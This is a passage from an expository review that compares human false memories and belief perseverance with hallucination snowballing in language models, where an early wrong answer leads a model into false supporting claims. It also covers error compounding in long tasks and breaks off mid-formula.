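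In the first experiment, 272 people watched flickering visual noise online and imagined a striped pattern tilted in a particular direction. On the last trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. Its tilt either matched the imagined pattern or was at right angles to it. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who realises that real patterns may appear starts looking for them.

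When the pattern people imagined matched the real one, 41% judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when it did not. If people discounted what they meant to imagine, a match should have made them less likely to call the pattern real. Among people whose patterns matched, those who judged the pattern real also reported more vivid imagery (an average of 3.12, compared with 2.16). They might have rated the vividness of the real pattern instead of their imagery, so a second experiment showed 339 people no pattern at all. Those who wrongly believed they had seen one again reported more vivid imagery (2.80, compared with 2.29). Both results fit the idea that imagination and perception mix into a single signal, which people judge to be real when it passes a threshold.

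A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a threshold produces errors. Suppose that the strength *S* of imagined signals follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation 0.5, and that any signal above 1.5 seems real. The share that passes is

$$P(S > 1.5) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.5 - \mu}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With a mean of 1.0, the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and 16% of imagined signals pass. If repeated imagining raised the mean to 1.25, 31% would pass. A modest increase in strength would nearly double the errors, although the threshold had not moved. Dijkstra and Fleming did not test whether repetition strengthens imagery in this way.

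The researchers looked for a shared measure of strength in brain scans from an earlier study, in which people rated how vivid their images were and how clearly they saw briefly shown pictures. Both ratings correlated with activity in the same three regions towards the front of the brain. The researchers then tested whether the activity patterns that separated strong from weak experiences in one task also did so in the other. The patterns did, but with only 52 to 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This is evidence of some overlap, but not that a single signal determines whether an experience seems real.

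Strength cannot be the only criterion. As *Imagery* points out, people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and they can often summon or move an image at will, which they cannot do with a real object. When strength does mislead people, they may have little insight into the error. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that people's confidence ratings for such judgements did not separate imagined signals from real ones.

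All these experiments concern judgements people make while looking. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* calls this reality testing and distinguishes it from reality monitoring, which concerns memories. A participant who pictures a childhood accident knows at the time that they are imagining it, and any confusion comes a week or two later. A similar threshold might apply to the strength of a memory, but these experiments do not show that it does.

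### Whether warnings help

If people confuse sources because they don't check them carefully, a warning should help. *The Effect of Imagination Inflation on Memory for Recently Performed Actions*, by Wade, Da Silva and colleagues, cites two published tests in which it did, one by Niedzwienska and one by Landau and von Glahn. In those tests, the warning came a week or two after the imagination exercise, just before the memory test. Wade and colleagues' own experiment, a student project with 90 undergraduates, found no benefit from warnings when only half an hour separated the stages. Warning people before they imagined the actions even increased one kind of error, perhaps because the wording was confusing.

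Thomas and Bulevich's second experiment suggests that people need to know which details to look for. They warned all 324 participants that some of the actions they had imagined were not in the first session. They also told half of them to search their memory for particular details, such as the feel of an object in the hand or closing their eyes to imagine. The table shows how often people claimed to have performed new actions that they had imagined five times.

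| Group and delay before the test | Warning only | Warning and directions |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, two weeks | 46% | 31% |
| Older adults, two days | 20% | 6% |
| Younger adults, two weeks | 20% | 19% |

The warning alone seems to have had little effect. In the first experiment, which had no such warning, the two-week figures were 41% for older adults and 20% for younger adults. The directions helped older adults but not younger ones, who may already have been using these details.

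A warning could reduce errors by making people stricter, but they would then also reject more real memories. Suppose, in the invented example, that real memories have a mean strength of 2.0 and the same spread. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.75 would cut the false memories that people accept from 31% back to 16%, but would also cut the real memories they accept from 84% to 69%. Thomas and Bulevich's directions did not cause such a loss. After two weeks, older adults who received them still recognised 89% of the actions that they had both performed and later imagined five times, compared with 92% without the directions. They had become better at telling real memories from false ones, which supports source confusion as the explanation.

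Other attempts to reduce these false memories have failed. Observation inflation persisted when Lindner and colleagues warned people just before the test or told them to focus on signs that they had performed the action themselves. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) reports that training people to pay attention to sources did not reduce false memory reports.

### Whether remembering is a kind of imagining

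*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* traces imagination inflation to a network of brain systems that people use both to remember the past and to imagine the future. Remembering involves rebuilding an event from stored information, so a separate process has to keep track of whether the result came from experience, from other people or from imagination. Inflation occurs when that process fails and people mistake something they imagined for a memory.

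The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and argues that remembering is simply imagining an event from one's own past, provided that the system producing the scene is working reliably. On his view, the scene need not contain any information from the original experience. Causal theorists, who follow a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, disagree. They hold that a person remembers an event only if their experience of it left a trace that helps to produce the memory.

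Michaelian and causal theorists can agree that someone who "remembers" breaking a window that never broke is mistaken. They disagree about someone who did break a window, retains no memory trace of it, and now pictures the event correctly from general knowledge of their childhood home and what their parents have said. Michaelian can count this as remembering if a reliable system produced the scene. Causal theorists reply that the person has only reconstructed the event, because nothing in the scene comes from their experience of it.

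Brain scans do not settle the question. According to *Defining imagination*, regions that process context respond more strongly when people remember past events, while the front of the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex respond more strongly when they imagine future ones. Causal theorists might see the richer context as a trace of the original experience, while Michaelian could accept the difference as one between two kinds of imagining. The difference may also arise because the remembered events were in the past and the imagined ones in the future.

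## People who come to believe what they were asked to invent or explain

In the imagination experiments, researchers chose the false event and participants only pictured it. A language model comes up with its own false claim and states it, as when it writes that 9677 is not prime. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position by making witnesses invent answers and by having people write explanations for things that never happened.

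### Witnesses who have to make something up

In 1998, Ackil and Zaragoza introduced a procedure called forced confabulation. Children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions about it, some about things the clip did not show. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a review, gives the example of asking what someone stole when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if they did not know, while a control group answered only when they were sure.

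A week later, the researchers warned participants that some of the questions had been about things that never happened. They then asked participants whether they had talked about each detail the week before and whether they had seen it in the clip. In every age group, participants who had been made to guess claimed to have seen some of the details they had invented, and children made this mistake more often than adults. The people who had to guess had known at the time that they were making the details up, and there was evidence that they would not have answered without pressure.

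Someone who makes this source error can still know that they gave the answer, because they can say yes to both questions. Their mistake is thinking they were reporting something from the film when they were guessing. To judge how reliable their own statement is, a person has to remember how they arrived at it as well as that they made it. Similarly, a model's context shows that the model wrote "No" but not how close the decision was.

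An interviewer can make the error more likely by confirming invented answers. In 2001 Zaragoza and colleagues had an interviewer tell people that some of their invented answers were correct and respond neutrally to others. Confirmation led to more false memories a week later and made people more confident in them. One to two months later, people were also more likely to bring up the confirmed events without prompting. Some of this extra trust is reasonable, because a witness might well assume that the interviewer knows what happened in the film.

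People may also come to believe their inventions only after a delay. Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) made people invent whole events, with characters, places and actions that the film had never shown. Participants resisted strongly, and few of them had false memories after one week. After eight weeks, however, they freely reported their inventions nearly half the time, even when they had correctly rejected the same events at one week. They evidently knew at first that they had made the events up, but later forgot this and still remembered the events.

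The rate may be lower for everyday events. *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* points out that most of these experiments use emotionally negative films, and that people absorb misinformation about negative events more readily than about neutral or positive ones. It is less clear whether this also holds for misinformation that people invent themselves.

### Explaining a childhood event

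In *Explain this*, Sharman, Manning and Garry (2005) used a procedure much like that of the 1996 imagination experiment. Instead of imagining four of the eight target events, participants wrote explanations of how each might have come about in their own childhood, before they turned ten. Afterwards, they were more confident that those four events had happened than that the other four had.

So inflation can occur without an instruction to imagine. It is harder to say whether it can occur without imagery, because someone who explains how they might have broken a window will probably picture the window. The result also fits the familiarity account, since explaining an event should make it come to mind more easily. Sharman (2003) had developed that account further in *Source-Specifying Information Affects Imagination Inflation*.

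Explaining can also change beliefs about things that have not happened yet. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues, people who explained a possible outcome in someone's life came to think it more likely. They could not have mistaken the explanation for a memory of the outcome, which rules out the usual kind of source error. That error remains possible for childhood events, where a participant may confuse the explanation with a memory, or may know they made it up and still find it persuasive. The rise in confidence alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

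### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance is the tendency to go on believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied it in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), using the question of whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, on which most students have no firm opinion.

Each student read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw their answers to a test that offered risky and cautious options. The successful firefighter had made the risky choices in the cases given to half of the students and the cautious choices in the cases given to the rest. In the first experiment, all the students who read the cases then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Most of them next learned that the researchers had made up part of the information, that other students had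 received cases pointing the opposite way, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship. Finally, everyone gave their personal beliefs anonymously.

For five new test questions, students estimated what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make, and the researchers subtracted the second figure from the first. Students who had not learned that the cases were false averaged 41.8 if they had read that risk-taking helps and −10.9 if they had read the opposite, a gap of 52.7 points. Among students who had learned the truth, the averages were 31.7 and −5.5, a gap of 37.2 points. On the combined measure of belief, the decline in the gap was not statistically significant.

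The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. This time the researchers told students that the two cases were entirely made up. The table shows the gap between students who had read opposite cases. If learning the truth had fully undone the effect of the cases, the gaps in the last two columns would be close to zero.

| Measure of belief | Did not learn the truth, no explanation | Learned the truth after explaining | Learned the truth, no explanation |
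|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices on the original test (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Risky choices on five new questions (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (−4 to 4 scale) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The gap among students who had explained the relationship was 67 to 84% as large as the gap among students who never learned the truth. Without an explanation, it was 15 to 48%. Beliefs can therefore persist without a written explanation, but writing one makes them much more persistent. Each group had only ten students, and on the first measure alone the effect of explaining was not significant. The design also lacked a group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth, so explaining might have strengthened the belief before students learned the truth, as well as protecting it afterwards.

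The content of the explanation also seems to matter. Some students gave a general reason, such as that a firefighter must brave danger to save people from a burning building. Others merely restated that the better firefighter had chosen the riskier options. In the first experiment, beliefs survived more strongly among students who had given a general reason. Such a reason doesn't mention the two cases, so it seems just as good after they are discredited. The second experiment showed a link in the same direction, but it was weaker and not statistically significant.

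None of this requires a source error. When Anderson and colleagues questioned the students afterwards, all of them could explain that the cases were invented, and none doubted it. They thought the cases had little to do with whether the relationship was real. One student, who had read that risk-taking helps, predicted that the experiment would fail because nobody could possibly believe the opposite. The students also knew that the explanation was their own work, but they still gave it too much weight. This over-reliance is the closest human parallel to a model that justifies a wrong answer and then treats the justification as support.

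The students might also have stuck to their beliefs because they had already stated them. Before revealing the truth, Anderson and colleagues had asked them what relationship the cases showed. The researchers thought this explanation unlikely because the students had described only the two cases and had not said what they believed about firefighters in general. An earlier study with the same materials left out the question and still found that beliefs persisted.

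A harder objection is that keeping the belief may be reasonable. A student who thinks about firefighting for the first time may notice something true about it, and that insight is still true even if the case that prompted it was false. Anderson and colleagues accept this for individual students. But chance decided which cases each student read, and the two groups ended up with opposing beliefs. The procedure had led students to look for reasons on one side only, so the researchers suggested asking people to explain the opposite relationship too. Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, likewise linked a person's belief to the causal arguments that come to mind most easily. The false cases may not be necessary. Anderson and Kellam (1992), in *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, used a purely hypothetical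 explanation task to shift people's initial beliefs about firefighters.

Implanted childhood memories seem easier to undo. *Unringing the bell* describes a procedure by Oeberst and colleagues for people who had come to remember false events over three interviews. The interviewer reminded them that memories can come from photographs or from what relatives say, and explained that people rebuild their memories each time they recall them. They found that this reversed many of the false memories. The result fits the idea that the memories rested on a source error, which a reminder about sources can correct. The firefighter students had made no such error. The comparison is loose, though, because a childhood event and a theory about firefighters differ in many other ways.

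### Whether errors in recall come back

People make errors on memory tests without being pressed to. In *The repetition of errors in recall*, Laming (2022) reanalysed four experiments to see whether people's wrong answers resembled their own earlier ones. In one experiment, 36 people saw sets of nine pictures, each showing an object in a shop window. Every picture in a set had its own colour, object, location and place in the sequence. Participants were then given one of these features and had to supply the other three, guessing if necessary. They answered 36 questions for each set.

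One participant's answers show how an error spreads. The seventh picture showed a green cup at the top left. When the cue was "bottom left", the participant wrongly answered that a blue cup had been there and that it was the seventh picture. When the next cue was "seventh", the participant answered that the picture had shown a blue cup at the bottom left.

Participants repeated the whole of the wrong answer they had just given on 185 of the 279 trials where they could have done so (66%). They repeated an older wrong answer in full on 557 of another 2,016 trials where that was possible (28%). Laming calculated that chance would have produced fewer than one repetition of the first kind and about five of the second.

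That calculation treats every guess as equally likely. People who favour certain guesses, or who misremember a picture in a stable way, would repeat answers more often than calculated even if their first answer didn't influence the second. But neither tendency easily explains why participants repeated an answer so much more often when they had just given it. The experiment can't show whether they mistook the earlier answer for a memory of the picture, which would be a source error, or knowingly reused a guess because they had nothing better.

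People repeat their mistakes much less often when they see the correct answer. *Testing before learning* cites an experiment by Knight and colleagues in which people guessed at word pairs before studying them. On the final test, they repeated their wrong guesses less than 10% of the time. According to the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, learning only that an answer was wrong doesn't help much, and people need to see the right one.

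In an experiment reported in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people made two decisions in a row on each trial. When they were confident in a wrong first decision, they tended to stay with it, while low confidence helped them notice and correct the error. This held even after the researchers accounted for the strength of the evidence and whether the first decision was correct.

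With feedback, people correct their confident errors more readily than their hesitant ones. Butterfield and Metcalfe discovered this hypercorrection effect in 2001. As *Predicting as a learning strategy* describes, students answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and then saw the correct answers. Five minutes later, they remembered the corrections better for wrong answers they had been more confident in. The usual explanation is that surprise makes people pay more attention to the correction. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* found the same effect among students in a college horticulture course. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) found it for false memories of events as well as for errors of general knowledge.

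However, people do not accept every surprising correction. *Memory and truth* gave some participants false feedback and measured how confidence in an answer correlated with later remembering the feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1. For wrong answers followed by true feedback, the correlation was 0.32, so people were more likely to correct errors they had been confident about. For right answers followed by false feedback, it was −0.17, so more confident people were more likely to resist the feedback. Surprise alone would have made both correlations positive. People who are confidently right may have other knowledge that supports their answer and contradicts the false feedback.

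Corrections can also wear off. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports that after a week, people still corrected confident errors more often than hesitant ones. But they corrected fewer errors overall than immediately after feedback, and their confident errors were more likely to come back. Fazio found that confident errors stayed corrected for a week, but that result covers only errors that people had corrected after feedback.

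Remembering a mistake seems to help people correct it. In an experiment reported in *How does error correction occur during lexical learning?* (Iwaki, Takahashi and Kaneko, 2024), people tried to recall both their original errors and the correct answers. Hypercorrection appeared only when they could still recall the error, and further exposure to their own errors improved later recall of the correct answers.

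## How one wrong answer leads a model to false supporting claims

A language model that answers a yes-or-no question before working it out then has to justify an answer it has already given, much as the firefighter students did. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later experiments build on the design.

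### Questions that need several steps

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes for the prime number questions and always no for the other two sets. To justify a wrong answer, a model would need to cite a factor, a senator or a flight, which the researchers could check.

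These questions take several steps to answer. To show by trial division that 9677 is prime, a person has to try the 25 primes from 2 to 97, because a number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root (here about 98.4). In one flight question, a traveller wants to get from city B to city E. Flights from B go only to F and M, and flights from those two cities go only to K, D, J and I, where every route ends. By following the routes one flight at a time, a person finds that the traveller cannot reach E.

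A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation before producing each token. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Merrill and Sabharwal implying that a transformer cannot solve problems of this kind in one step, unless some standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. The result applies only to sufficiently large inputs, and a model could in principle memorise the 2,094 primes in the range. Still, both models often answered wrongly, and they rarely wrote any working first. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of GPT-3.5's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4's.

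According to the researchers, the form of the question leads the model to begin with "Yes" or "No", as people often do. The model cannot compute the answer before writing that token, so the token is sometimes wrong. The model then writes an explanation that fits it. For example, if the model is asked whether a prime number is prime and answers "No", any factorisation it offers as support is false.

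### The same claim in a new session

To see whether the models could recognise their false supporting claims, the researchers asked the same model about each claim in a new session that didn't include the original answer. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677 (dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5).

The researchers counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in a separate session. If the model accepted the claim again, it may have lacked the relevant knowledge. For example, GPT-4 wrote that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, and gave the same wrong answer when asked separately.

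GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, averaged over the three sets. In a 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added Meta's Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94%, and reran the tests on OpenAI's models as they stood in March 2024. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions the model got wrong, then the share of the resulting false claims it rejected.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
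|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 82%, 97% | 68%, 37% | 31%, 69% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 88%, 94% | 75%, 93% | 87%, 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97%, 97% | 50%, 87% | 53%, 97% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 97%, 96% | 95%, 99% | 74%, 77% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 76%, 93% | 99%, 97% | 53%, 90% |

The results differ greatly between the sets, which the averages do not show. In 2023 GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so most of its errors about primes do not count as snowballing. Its published rejection rate for senators, 69%, also differs slightly from the published counts, which give 64% (98 of 153).

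### Whether the models simply tended to say no

The supporting claims were false, so a model that answered "no" to all of them would have scored 100%. (For senators there was also a question about the state, to which the correct answer could be "yes".) The researchers did not include true claims for comparison, such as that 13 is a factor of 9685. Without them, a model's rejection of 90% of false factors doesn't show how well it can tell false factors from true ones. It can do so well if it rejects only 10% of true factors, but hardly at all if it rejects 85% of them.

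This problem is most serious for the primes. The wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up were both "no", so a tendency to say "no" about numbers could produce both. GPT-3.5's results changed between 2023 and March 2024 as we'd expect if that tendency had grown. Its wrong "no" answers rose from 68% to 95%, and its rejections of its own factors rose from 37% to 99%. "No" is also a good guess for anyone who can't do the division, since only one whole number in 13 is a multiple of 13.

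For the flight and senator questions, the wrong answer was "yes" and the correct follow-up answer was "no", so a general tendency towards either word cannot explain the results. A tendency to say yes when asked whether something exists and no when asked about a particular example might explain them. But GPT-4 could also say yes about a particular example. It correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, and correctly denied its earlier claim that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. The flight and senator questions are therefore better evidence of snowballing than the questions about primes.

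Even if the model simply tended to answer no, its answers would still contradict each other, because it asserts a claim in one session and denies it in another. The missing comparison matters for the stronger conclusion that the model had the knowledge to avoid the false claim.

### Asking for the working first

If the early "Yes" or "No" causes the errors, writing out the reasoning before the answer should reduce them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to 4%, and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9%.

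GPT-4 still made 58 errors on 1,500 questions, and 55 of them (95%) included a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Although that share is high, the number of GPT-4 answers with snowballed claims fell from 1,086 to 55. The mistakes now started in the reasoning steps. In one answer, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, and in the next step it chose the flight that did not exist.

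The instruction did not help Llama 2 on average, and it worked less well on longer questions. When the researchers combined three problems into one, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime, the models again committed to answers too early. Even with the instruction, GPT-4 was wrong 57% of the time and GPT-3.5 60%.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, made little difference. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.9, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 82%, and the share of false claims it rejected fell from 87% to 85%. More randomness can change the first word, but it gives the model no extra computation before that word. With Llama 2, the researchers also tried beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and can drop one that started badly. It reduced errors about primes but increased errors about senators,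 and the average stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from the training text. People correct many mistakes while drafting, but the finished text seldom shows the corrections, so it contains few examples of a writer taking back an earlier statement. The researchers suggest training models on text in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and a correct solution.

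### The same question with and without an earlier error

A model's tendency to favor yes or no matters less if researchers ask the same question twice, with and without the earlier error in the context, because the tendency should affect both answers. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this design with models that read images.

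In a small preliminary test, researchers asked GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that could read images) and two open models to describe pictures. When a description contained a mistake, they asked the model about the same detail, both in that conversation and separately. For questions that a model answered correctly when asked separately, it repeated the mistake more than 59% of the time when the description was in the context. This nearly replicates the 2023 result with models' own errors, and it does not depend on the models rejecting a claim.

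The main experiment used 4,973 conversations in which the researchers had planted false descriptions. Every open model lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy, and the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71% to 15%. GPT-4V fell only from 60% to 52%, and in some answers it pointed out the error in the description. The models' own mistakes might mislead them more or less than these planted descriptions did.

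More recent models show the same variation. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in six-turn conversations about an image. In the third turn, the user asked a question that assumed something false about the image. Between the first and fifth turns, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 68% to 49% for GPT-5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi K2.5. In the last turn, the user told the models to look closely at the image again, and accuracy rose to 74% for Gemini and 78% for GPT-5, so these models could evidently still use the image. However, the false assumption came from the user, and some turns may have had harder questions than others, so these figures do not measure how much models rely on their own errors.

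### Replacing the first error

Two errors in one answer may be unrelated. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each later error in an image description followed logically from the first or was independent. A more direct test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, is to change the first error and see how the rest of the answer changes. Asking the model to show its working before it answers delays the answer but also gives the model more computation, so we can't tell from the improvement how much harm the early answer did by itself.

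Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran such a test on three models: ALLaM-2-7B, GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. Their own questions had produced at most one usable error, so they switched to 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts. They kept 111 of the 600 answers, in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models didn't correct themselves in any of these 111 answers.

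The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced it with the correct one, and let the model continue the answer from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. For the reasoning model it fell from 100% to 42%, though this figure is based on only 19 answers.

Replacing the first error with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one, so the benefit of the correction is weaker evidence than it seems that the first error caused the later ones. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both replacements, 55% of the continuations were free of errors after the correct fact and 61% after the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

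How the researchers chose the answers may explain much of the drop. They kept answers in which the model had built on its error, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors whatever came before it. The same regression to the mean complicated the 1996 imagination experiment. The researchers could have measured this effect by restarting each answer from its original error, with a slight change of wording.

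When Sadi and colleagues asked each original question again on its own, as an open question, the models answered 2 of 111 correctly. They had made the first error because they did not know the answer, not because an early word had kept them from giving it. This is consistent with the 2023 result, which concerned the supporting claims, because a model may not know who won a prize but still recognise a false statement about the person it named. Open questions avoid any bias towards yes or no, but these did not test whether the models would have rejected their later claims.

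*Reliability Scales Inversely* reports an experiment that leaves the first false claim in place and changes how the model continues. A stronger model scores each possible next token. The procedure then lowers the probability of tokens on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. After a first unsupported claim, the procedure reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% across six models. Applying it only between that claim and the next one prevented 21 to 60% of the second unsupported claims. A first error in the context therefore does not make a second inevitable. But some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's information in the scores.

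The same paper found that models seem less uncertain about later errors than about the first. It measured uncertainty by semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers repeatedly. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. Detection methods that rely on uncertainty are therefore more likely to miss the later errors.

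### Consistency or learned association

Zhang and colleagues think that models continue in a way that is consistent with what they have already written. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a different account, based on associations between groups of words. They measure how strongly words *s* in the input favour words *o* in the output as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

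Suppose a factorisation appears in 2% of all answers but in 60% of those that begin with "No". The association is log 30, or about 3.4. If the groups of words in the input occur independently, their associations can be added. The model outputs an error when the error's total is larger than the correct answer's.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which a model has to name a successful singer born in New York. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to name Elton John, who composed songs for the film but was not born in New York. The sentence gives no reason to choose him, but its words are associated with his name. The researchers suggest that snowballing works the same way, with a false statement in the context strengthening the association with further false statements.

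The consistency and association accounts make different predictions when the context mentions an error only to deny it. If the text says that 9677 is not 13 × 745, a model that stays consistent with the text should avoid that factorisation, while a model that follows associations may still produce it. Sun and colleagues present their account of snowballing as an intuition and do not test this prediction. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the words in an answer depend on one another. Still, the association account fits over-reliance as well as the consistency account does.

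Sadi and colleagues tested a related idea, that attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the text) retrieves associated words whether or not they are true. They compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which do not, all trained on the same text. When the context contained a false statement, the largest Pythia model repeated it in 650 of 666 tests and the largest Mamba model in 566. However, the prompts included an instruction to answer only from the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the statement.

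### Early commitment in newer models

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave short factual questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the correct answer. This total was at least 20% in 16 to 47% of the wrong answers, and that share of wrong answers rose with model size.

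In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens that could begin it, "Saint", "St" and "C", had probabilities of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.13, or about 0.49 together. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, which was "Mos" at 0.31, so the model answered incorrectly.

The 16 to 47% figure probably overstates how often a model was close to the right answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the first token matched the correct answer and the model went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" counts towards the correct answer even if the model was already likely to continue with "Levine". The remaining cases, in which the first token itself was wrong, made up only 3 to 10% of all wrong answers.

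Diffusion language models offer another way to test early commitment, because they fill in an answer over several passes and need not work from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that such a model can settle on its final answer before it finishes the working that precedes that answer in the text. In all three models, delaying the final answer improved accuracy more than delaying part of the working. However, the answer template encouraged early answers, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

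Reasoning models write their working before their answer, but they may settle on that answer long before they state it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which an open model mentioned the decisive fact in its working but kept the answer it had already settled on.

Reasoning can also lead a model to commit early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the probabilities that the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to multiple-choice options as it reasoned. In 33.8% of its wrong answers, the final wrong option took the lead by the halfway point and kept it. On average, the correct option had started slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268, but it lost the lead within the first quarter of the reasoning and did not regain it.

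Reconsidering a claim does not always help either. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that corrected a false claim, then used an unjustified assumption to reach another false conclusion. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), one model repeated a false sentence endlessly and never reached a valid answer. Models also do not always build on what they have written, whether it is right or wrong. In the same paper, another model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a band in its reasoning but named Fred Hager in its answer.

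## How earlier errors raise the rate of later ones in long tasks

When a model's false claims snowball within one answer, the later claims usually support the first. In a long task, an early error may also make unrelated later errors more likely. Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. To detect it, researchers need to know how many errors to expect without it.

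### A constant chance of error

Suppose a task has *t* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. If *p* stays the same throughout and errors are independent, the model completes the task with probability *p*^*t*. The length it can reach with a chosen probability of success *s* is then

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
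|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) take an optimistic view of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, because a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps but makes tasks ten times as long feasible. They also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If every step were equally hard, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.81% per step. Newer models have since replaced both of these 2025 models, so the scores illustrate the formula rather than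 what current models can do.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. Training can reduce *e* but not eliminate it. LeCun repeated his claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

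The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate and argues that a small share of key tokens determines whether a long text stays coherent. But concentrating errors in fewer tokens does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. An answer with ten key tokens, each with a 10% error rate, would be correct 35% of the time, compared with 37% for one with 100 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate. The objection holds only if models make fewer errors in total than LeCun assumed, or if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

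### Whether models recover

Recovery makes a larger difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability *r*. Over a long task, the chance of being on track at a given step settles at

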